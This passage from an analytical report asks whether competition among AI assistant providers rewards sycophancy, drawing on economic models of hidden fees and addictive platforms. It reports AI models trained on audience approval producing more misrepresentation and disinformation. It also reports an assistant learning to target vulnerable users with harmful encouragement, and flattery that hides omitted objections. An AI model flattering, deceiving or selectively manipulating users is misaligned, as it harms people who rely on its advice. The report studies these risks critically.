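The researchers also compared nine language models with survey answers from real Americans on topics such as gender, race and climate. Weighted mixes of the models generally matched a person's answers better than any single model, and adding models improved the match.

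A final set of simulations modeled small markets with up to six providers, which took turns offering the user a better deal if doing so also benefited the provider. The user's result never fell below the theoretical minimum and was often well above it. In most cases it rose considerably when a second provider joined the first. The simulations used tables of numbers in place of language models or people, so they test the mathematics more than the behavior of real markets.

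None of the experiments involved flattery. They used moral scenarios, films and opinion surveys, which people tend to disagree about, so different models are likely to err in different directions. In conversations where the user wants to hear that she is right, the models might all err in the same direction.

### Personalised and anonymous assistants

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the first paper's model from one kind of user to many users who want different things. It compares assistants that can treat each user differently, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can, with anonymous assistants that must treat everyone alike, such as a model that anyone can download.

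With personalised assistants, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know. A provider that gave one user poor advice would risk losing influence over her to a rival with a better offer. It could improve its offer to her without changing what it tells anyone else. This result requires only some of the providers to meet the alignment condition.

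With anonymous assistants, the same condition can produce a market in which nobody learns anything. The proof uses an abstract game, but a political version is easier to follow. Suppose two parties each sponsor an assistant that knows which of ten polling places a town's voters must use. Each party values getting its own supporter to the right place at 1/3 and keeping the other party's supporter at home at 2/3. A voter gets 0.9 from reaching the right place, 0.1 from staying at home, and an expected payoff of only 0.09 from guessing.

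If each assistant must tell everyone the same thing, a party that reveals the location gets 1/3, because both voters then vote. If both parties stay silent, both voters stay at home and each party gets 2/3. Neither party gains by revealing the location, so both voters get 0.1 instead of 0.9. With personalised assistants, each party tells its own supporter where to go, so competition raises each voter's payoff to 0.9 and lowers each party's to 1/3.

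Anonymous assistants can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, in which each provider's own values are a mix of its users' values. Providers then gain when their users do, so they have no reason to withhold information that helps everyone. But this can fail when a new kind of user arrives. In one example, a provider with one user tells her the truth, and she gets the best possible result. Then a second user joins, whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. Because the provider can't treat the two differently, it stops informing either of them, and the first user's result falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalisation, the original users would keep their guarantees.

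Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixes of models approximated each group's answers fairly well, though very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to match. The error for the stricter condition was 30–40% larger, and many single models were almost unrelated to the preferences of at least one group. Adding one or two models greatly reduced that problem. The survey answers came from existing models that weren't competing for these groups, so the test shows whether the conditions are plausible but not whether competition has the predicted effect.

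For flattery, personalisation could have the opposite effect. In the threshold model, users who notice flattery protect those who don't, because a provider can't flatter the second group without losing users from the first. If 40% notice, a provider that treats everyone alike loses 1.2 points by flattering. A provider that could recognise the other 60% and flatter only them would gain 1.2 points (0.6 × 2). Williams and colleagues' assistant similarly learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The personalisation theorem excludes this case because it assumes that each user can tell which assistant serves her best.

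### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from an audience that judges only its words. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

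For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who said what they thought of the two versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought. The trained models then competed with their untrained versions before a simulated audience, and GPT-4o checked the texts for false or harmful content.

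The results for text feedback, which won slightly more on average, were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
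| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false content is misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, the trained model described a watch case as silicone in one sales pitch when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of texts for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

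The paper's abstract makes the link between winning and lying look stronger than it was. It pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure means that the trained Llama won 56.3% of contests, not that purchases rose by 6.3%. The two figures also come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, although disinformation rose slightly more for Llama.

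Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is from about 23 sales pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Three checks of the untrained model had found between 18 and 26 such pitches, so the rise could easily be noise. Qwen's increase in disinformation is much more convincing, from 17 social media posts to 49.

Misbehaviour did not always increase with success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40–57% in the sales task although it won barely more contests than before, while Llama won more social media contests and spread less disinformation. The results are therefore good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but weaker evidence that lying helps a model win.

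### What the simulated audience leaves out

El and Zou partly checked the simulation against people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so GPT-4o-mini seems to predict people's taste in sales pitches fairly well.

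But the participants saw only the pitch, so they couldn't buy the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone and stop trusting the seller, and the simulated customers couldn't either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. They didn't run the human test on campaign statements or social media posts.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age, education and income, the models won at least as often as before. On average, populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18%, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. Since those last two harms increased only with the biographies, the increases could be artifacts of the simulation.

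The simulation also provides less evidence about competition than its name suggests, because during training the simulated audience chose between two drafts by the same model. A company with no rivals would train its model the same way if it kept whichever sales pitch sold best. El and Zou's "market competition" is therefore closer to OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks than to a contest between OpenAI and Google. To show that rivalry itself matters, they would have to compare this training with training in which several companies' models take customers from each other.

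None of the three tasks involves sycophancy in the strict sense either. A false claim about a watch case doesn't flatter the customer, and the audience wasn't asking for advice. The experiment is still relevant because sycophancy also starts with a reader approving of a text without having checked whether it's true.

### How users choose

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in their assumptions about how users choose. Collina and colleagues assume that the user picks the assistant that will give her the best outcomes, while El and Zou's audience picks the text it finds most appealing on reading. These assumptions match the two extremes of the threshold model, where a provider that flatters loses 6 points if everyone notices the harm and gains 2 if nobody does.

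Other economic models of AI providers also assume, optimistically, that users choose providers by the value they offer. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), which models how much computation providers choose to spend on each answer, users divide their demand according to the value each provider offers, or use none of them if all fall below a minimum. Such a model can't produce a market that rewards flattery unless its definition of value includes flattery.

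The providers' aims also differ from those of companies that sell subscriptions. In Collina and colleagues' game, a provider cares about what the user does, like a drug company that wants a prescription, and not about being chosen. Subscription companies do care about being chosen, which makes the way users choose more important. Such a company has to serve users well, whatever its other biases, if they can tell which assistant serves them best, but it has to please them if they choose what pleases them.

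Real users probably reward candour on some subjects and flattery on others, so a single assistant could face both incentives. A user will notice when code the assistant praised fails a minute later, but may never find out that its advice about a quarrel was bad. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the harm can compound as flattery builds trust. Consistent with this division, people in the experiments on user preference preferred flattery for personal dilemmas but not for decisions about money and work.

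However, people usually choose one main assistant for everything. If they choose it for its programming or its search results, how it talks to them about personal matters may have little effect on its market share. Flattery in those conversations would then depend more on how the company trains its models than on its rivals.

El and Zou could use their simulation to test how much it matters that users discover false claims. Simulated customers would discover them after some delay and refuse to buy from the same model again, and the delay and the share who find out would vary between runs. If misrepresentation stopped rising once, say, a quarter of customers found out, ordinary complaints and reviews might be enough to deter it. If it kept rising until nearly all of them did, users would need protection that doesn't depend on their noticing.

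## Comparison with older markets where competition exploited customers

Whether competition protects users depends largely on how many of them notice flattery and leave, as the threshold model showed. Companies in older markets have long profited from what customers overlook. Printer makers sell cheap printers and expensive ink, and banks advertise their accounts but not the penalty fees. Rivals could have exposed these practices, and economists have explained why they often don't. Those explanations can be compared with how AI companies and users behave.

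### Hidden charges

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains how charges that customers overlook can survive competition. It cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over its life.

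Suppose a product costs 100 to make. Half the buyers don't realise that they will later pay an extra 30 for something that costs the seller nothing to provide. The other half know about the charge and avoid it, which takes effort worth 5 to them. The charge brings in an average of 15 per buyer, so a seller breaks even at a price of 85:

85 + 0.5 × 30 = 100

Competition drives the price down to 85, because a seller that asked for more would lose buyers to one that asked for slightly less. Now an honest rival offers the product for 100 with nothing to pay later, and advertises that the other sellers add 30:

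| Buyer and seller | Price | Later charge or effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware buyer, ordinary seller | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| Informed buyer, ordinary seller | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Any buyer, honest seller | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Buyers who miss the advertisement compare 85 with 100 and choose the ordinary seller. Those who understand it also choose the ordinary seller, because they now know how to avoid the charge and would pay only 90 in total. The advertisement saves each buyer who understands it 25 but wins the honest seller no customers, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

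Competition keeps the hidden charge in place because it forces sellers to pass the money from it back to buyers through a lower price, which makes the dishonest sellers the best choice for anyone who understands the trick. These sellers lose 15 on each informed buyer but can't turn them away, because they can't tell them from the unaware buyers, on whom they make 15 each. An honest seller can't match the price of 85 without the charge, because it would lose 15 on every buyer.

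This works only if enough buyers overlook the charge. If a share *n* of them do, the price is 100 − 30*n*, and an informed buyer pays 105 − 30*n* in total. She prefers the ordinary seller if *n* is above 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. The model predicts that below that share, sellers will disclose the charge, cut it to 5, an amount nobody bothers to avoid, and sell the product for 95.

The charge is harder to sustain when customers learn from experience. Suppose each buyer faces it 12 times, and the unaware half pay it three times before they start avoiding it. The price falls to 55, but an informed buyer also spends 60 to avoid the charge 12 times. Her total is 115, so she now prefers the honest seller. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers do learn, paying fewer such fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new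 charges.

### Limits on credit card fees

The US CARD Act of 2009 limited some fees on consumer credit cards, including the fee for exceeding a credit limit, but did not cover small-business cards. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two kinds of card before and after the limits took effect, using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks.

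The limits cut annual borrowing costs on consumer cards by 1.6% of the average balance, and by 5.3% for customers with low credit scores. Applied to the $744 billion that Americans owed on their cards in early 2010, 1.6% comes to $11.9 billion a year. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates to compensate, although they could not rule out that banks recovered as much as 61% of the loss. They had only two years of data after the change, so they could not study longer-term effects.

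The law also required monthly statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance within 36 months. The share of accounts paying at that rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The change saved customers at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

In the invented example above, a ban on the charge would raise the price from 85 to 100. Unaware buyers would pay 15 less and informed buyers 10 more, so the ban would mostly move money between customers. Credit card customers as a whole, however, saved money, which Agarwal and colleagues say is possible only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook some fees. Banks were keeping some of the fee money as profit that rivals failed to compete away, so credit cards are not a pure case of competition causing exploitation.

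Regulators would find it harder to limit flattery than credit card late fees, which are sums of money they can count and cap. They could more easily require a notice, but notices were the part of the CARD Act that achieved little.

### Platforms that compete for attention

Hidden charges exploit what customers don't know, but in the model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), competition can harm even users who know exactly what they are getting. The platforms are free and earn money from the time people spend on them, and each chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but it gives users who have joined a stronger reason to spend another minute there.

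For their charts, Ichihashi and Kim assume that a user who gives a platform attention *a* gets a benefit of

1 − *e*^(−(*a* − *d*))

where *d* is how addictive the platform is. Each unit of attention also costs her 0.5, because she could have used the time for something else. Solving their example for a user with little attention to spare, and for one with more, gives these results:

| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's net benefit, one platform | User's net benefit, two platforms |
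|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

Whether competition harms or protects users depends on how much attention they have. The user with 0.6 units of attention would give all of it to a single platform even if it had no addictive features, so that platform gains nothing by adding them. Two platforms can take attention from each other, so both become more addictive, and her benefit falls by about a quarter. A single platform can get more attention from the user with 1.0 units, so it makes its service as addictive as it can without driving her away. Competition protects her because she can drop one of two platforms and spend more time on the other, which leads both to be less addictive.

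If addictive features are expensive enough to build, the platforms would all earn more by agreeing to limit them, but none would gain by limiting them alone. This is the same problem as in the two-firm flattery market described at the start.

Two of the model's other results are relevant to AI assistants. First, the race to be addictive depends on people using several platforms at once. If each user could join only one, platforms would compete to be chosen, and none would be addictive. Second, platforms that earn money only from a price unrelated to time spent also choose zero addictiveness, though users can still be better off with free, more addictive services because they don't pay for them.

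Ichihashi and Kim assume that people can't use an addictive service cautiously once they have joined it. Their model is also purely theoretical, and they leave open which features of real products count as addictive.

### Products that users would pay to abolish

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 US college students to measure how much people value social media. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and designed the offers so that the students had a financial reason to answer truthfully. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, these users were getting something valuable for free.

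The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the respondent's own. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for this and Instagram users $6, rather than needing compensation. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

A student who quits a social media platform on her own misses what her friends share there, but she would miss much less if everyone quit. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they kept using a platform they wished didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason. They ran the same kind of experiment on map apps, which people use without caring whether their friends do, and found that users valued the apps whether or not everyone else quit. According to their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), only 5% of respondents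 said they would prefer a world without map apps.

The students may not be typical. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. The students also knew that the collective shutdown would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the university, though those who thought the shutdown more likely were willing to pay more for it.

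Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this trap can arise with a single platform, so their results are not evidence that rivalry harms users. The results do show that people can use a product every day, and want money to give it up, while wishing it didn't exist. Repeat use therefore doesn't prove that an AI assistant benefits people.

### What these markets have in common

The older cases suggest three conditions under which competition fails to protect customers. Not every case meets all of them:

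| Market | Hidden or delayed harm | Whether a rival gains by informing customers | Why customers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charges | Hidden until after the purchase | No, informed buyers keep the low price and avoid the charge | The price looks lower, and for informed buyers it is |
| Credit card fees | Partly overlooked | Not measured, though a notice about interest changed little | Not measured |
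| Addictive platforms (the model) | Visible before joining | No, users already know | Each platform is still worth joining |
| TikTok and Instagram | Known to many users | Unlikely, since a student who leaves alone loses touch | Their friends are there |

Competition can therefore exploit customers even when the harm is not hidden. In these markets, a rival gains little by telling customers the truth, because they already know it or have a reason to stay anyway. AI assistant providers will repeat this pattern only if a candid company also fails to win the users it informs.

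### How visible flattery is

Flattery from an AI assistant is easier to notice than most hidden charges because users can read it on the screen, whereas buyers can't tell the cost of ink from a printer's price. Within a day of OpenAI's April 2025 update, users were mocking its flattery. In *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy*, the economist Khan (2026) describes criticising Claude for agreeing with her too readily. Claude agreed, and praised her for "continually" making astute observations, which she pointed out was more flattery.

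However, people don't always notice the part of flattery that harms them. The shopkeeper can see that her assistant called her plan visionary, but not which objections it left out. Even the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment mostly raised arguments for what people already thought, and people couldn't tell this from the conversation. If public mockery leads companies to remove the compliments but keep the one-sided arguments, the flattery becomes harder to detect. Gabaix and Laibson expect something similar with charges, which become less profitable as people learn about them and are replaced by new ones.

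The harm can also come late. The shopkeeper may need a year to find out that nobody wants her goods, and she may blame the economy, whereas a bank customer gets a statement that names the fee.

Free versions let people try a rival assistant before they pay for it, but a short trial mainly shows them the assistant's manner. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner appealed most in the first conversation. Free trials may therefore help a flattering assistant win new users, unless people test it on something they can check, such as a deliberately weak business idea.

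### What a candid company would gain by exposing flattery

Suppose a rival company advertises that ChatGPT tells people what they want to hear. A user who believes this could switch, or she could keep her familiar assistant and take a minute to write a standing instruction asking it to challenge her, or choose its "Candid" personality setting. Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues wrote such instructions. These users correspond to the informed buyers who spend 5 on avoiding the charge, and the company has paid for advertising that helps them get a better product from its rival.

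In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a buyer who learns about the charge becomes unprofitable, so every seller has a reason to keep her ignorant. The comparison with AI assistants fails because an informed ChatGPT subscriber still pays the same monthly fee. OpenAI can therefore offer a candid setting without losing money on the people who choose it, and has less reason to hide the problem than a printer maker has to hide the cost of ink.

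The provider also doesn't receive the money the user loses. When a buyer overlooks a charge, the seller receives that money, but if the shopkeeper loses her savings, the provider receives at most a few more months of subscription fees. The provider therefore gives up little by warning her, compared with what she loses if it doesn't. But it may also have little reason to find out how much harm its flattery does, because her loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

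Assistants are also more useful than printers for exposing each other's faults. A user can easily paste ChatGPT's praise into Claude and ask what the praise left out. Assistants may also help protect users from the hidden charges found in older markets. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 for a day's rental that cost them $80 to provide, and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and an add-on that renters had to cancel.

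Assistants that could cancel the add-on cut users' spending by $13.70 per rental day when the sellers didn't react. The saving fell to $8.70 when the sellers responded by raising their daily rates and reducing their fees. Renters without assistants paid about $0.40 more, too little to distinguish from no change. But the simulated renters read the small print on 83% of days, far more often than real customers do, and many still failed to act on it. The study also didn't test flattery, and an assistant that helps its user avoid a seller's fee may still flatter her about her choice of car.

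### Whether users can leave

A user can leave ChatGPT without persuading her friends to leave too. Assistants lack the shared network that kept students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study on TikTok, although a weaker version of the pressure may exist. A student might use an assistant only because her classmates do and she fears falling behind, while preferring that nobody had one. None of the social media experiments tested whether this happens with assistants.

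Stored memory is a more direct reason to stay. An assistant that knows a user's job, family and past projects saves her from explaining them again. She can ask it to write down what it knows and then give that to a rival, but she would lose much of the detail. If real memories make an assistant more agreeable, as the Meta researchers' synthetic profiles did, its longest-standing users may get the most flattery and lose the most by leaving.

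The past year's shift in web traffic towards Claude and Gemini suggests that many people switch assistants, or at least add a second one. It doesn't show why, but it makes it hard to argue that users are as stuck with one assistant as a student is with Instagram when all their friends are on it.

Using several assistants makes flattery easier to catch, because a user can compare their answers. But in Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms compete to be addictive because people use several of them, so each can take time from the others. A user with three assistants on her phone could therefore be a more tempting target for engagement-seeking than one who has committed to a single assistant.

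The outcome depends on whether attention is scarce. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, so assistants are unlikely to have used up the time people will give them. In the model, competition is then more likely to reduce addictive features. But if assistants compete with TikTok and television for the same free time, attention is already scarce, and competition is more likely to increase them. This is more plausible for companion apps, whose heaviest users talk to them for hours.

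### Whether exploited customers are the profitable ones

In the older markets, the customers who make the most mistakes are usually the most valuable. Printer buyers who ignore the cost of ink subsidize cheap printers for everyone else. Credit card customers with low credit scores paid the highest fees relative to what they borrowed.

A subscriber who talks to her assistant all day for a flat fee often costs the provider money. This fits Ichihashi and Kim's result that platforms have no reason to be addictive when they charge a price unrelated to use. But their user pays once, while a real subscriber decides each month whether to renew, so a provider still gains if she feels attached. An assistant that carries advertising is closer to their main model, in which platforms earn money from attention.

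Sycophancy doesn't fit this model well, because a compliment takes no extra time. The cost of serving heavy users is a reason to doubt that assistant providers will seek users' time the way social media companies do, but it isn't a reason to expect candour from assistants.

### The case that assistants repeat the pattern

The former consumer-protection officials writing for Georgetown Law come closest to making this case. They argue that agreeable chatbots are profitable and that companies are unlikely to adopt remedies that conflict with how they make money. Khan adds that training a model on users' approval separates what it learns from what is accurate, and that flattery early in a conversation can compound as later answers build on it.

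The comparison with older markets strengthens the argument that competition rewards sycophancy, because it explains why a candid rival might not solve the problem. The rival would gain few customers, since people who don't notice flattery have no reason to switch, and those who do notice can correct for it and stay. To advertise its candour, the rival would also have to tell people that their current assistant has been flattering them, which would be unwelcome to someone whose business plan it has just praised. A company that relies on user complaints would hear mostly about excessive compliments, because objections the assistant failed to raise are harder to notice.

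This case is strongest for private matters, where people get no later record of how the advice harmed them, and for companion apps, where a rival can't win users by doing some other task better. It is weakest on how much the provider gains. A printer maker can calculate what it earns from customers who overlook the cost of ink, but neither OpenAI nor any rival has published how much revenue flattery brings in.

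### The case that they don't

Khan expects the market to correct much of the problem. She writes that finance, medicine and science are developing assistants that don't flatter and selling them at premium prices, and that new businesses are emerging to monitor and certify AI services. She thinks private companies are likely to price the risks of sycophancy more effectively than federal regulation would. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also supports optimism about the market, because a company can't win users with extra flattery they don't want, whether or not those users understand the harm.

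The differences from older markets also support the view that competition does not reward sycophancy and engagement-seeking. Users can compare assistants in minutes, switch even if their friends don't, and ask one model to criticise another. Informed users remain profitable, while the heaviest users of flat-fee plans are often the least profitable. Public ridicule also changed ChatGPT faster than any disclosure rule changed credit cards.

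Khan gives no figures for the premium products or the auditors, so it is hard to judge how far this correction has gone. In her account, casual users also keep the flattering assistants while professionals pay for candid ones. Something similar happens in Gabaix and Laibson's market, where informed buyers protect themselves and unaware ones keep paying 115 for a product that costs 100.
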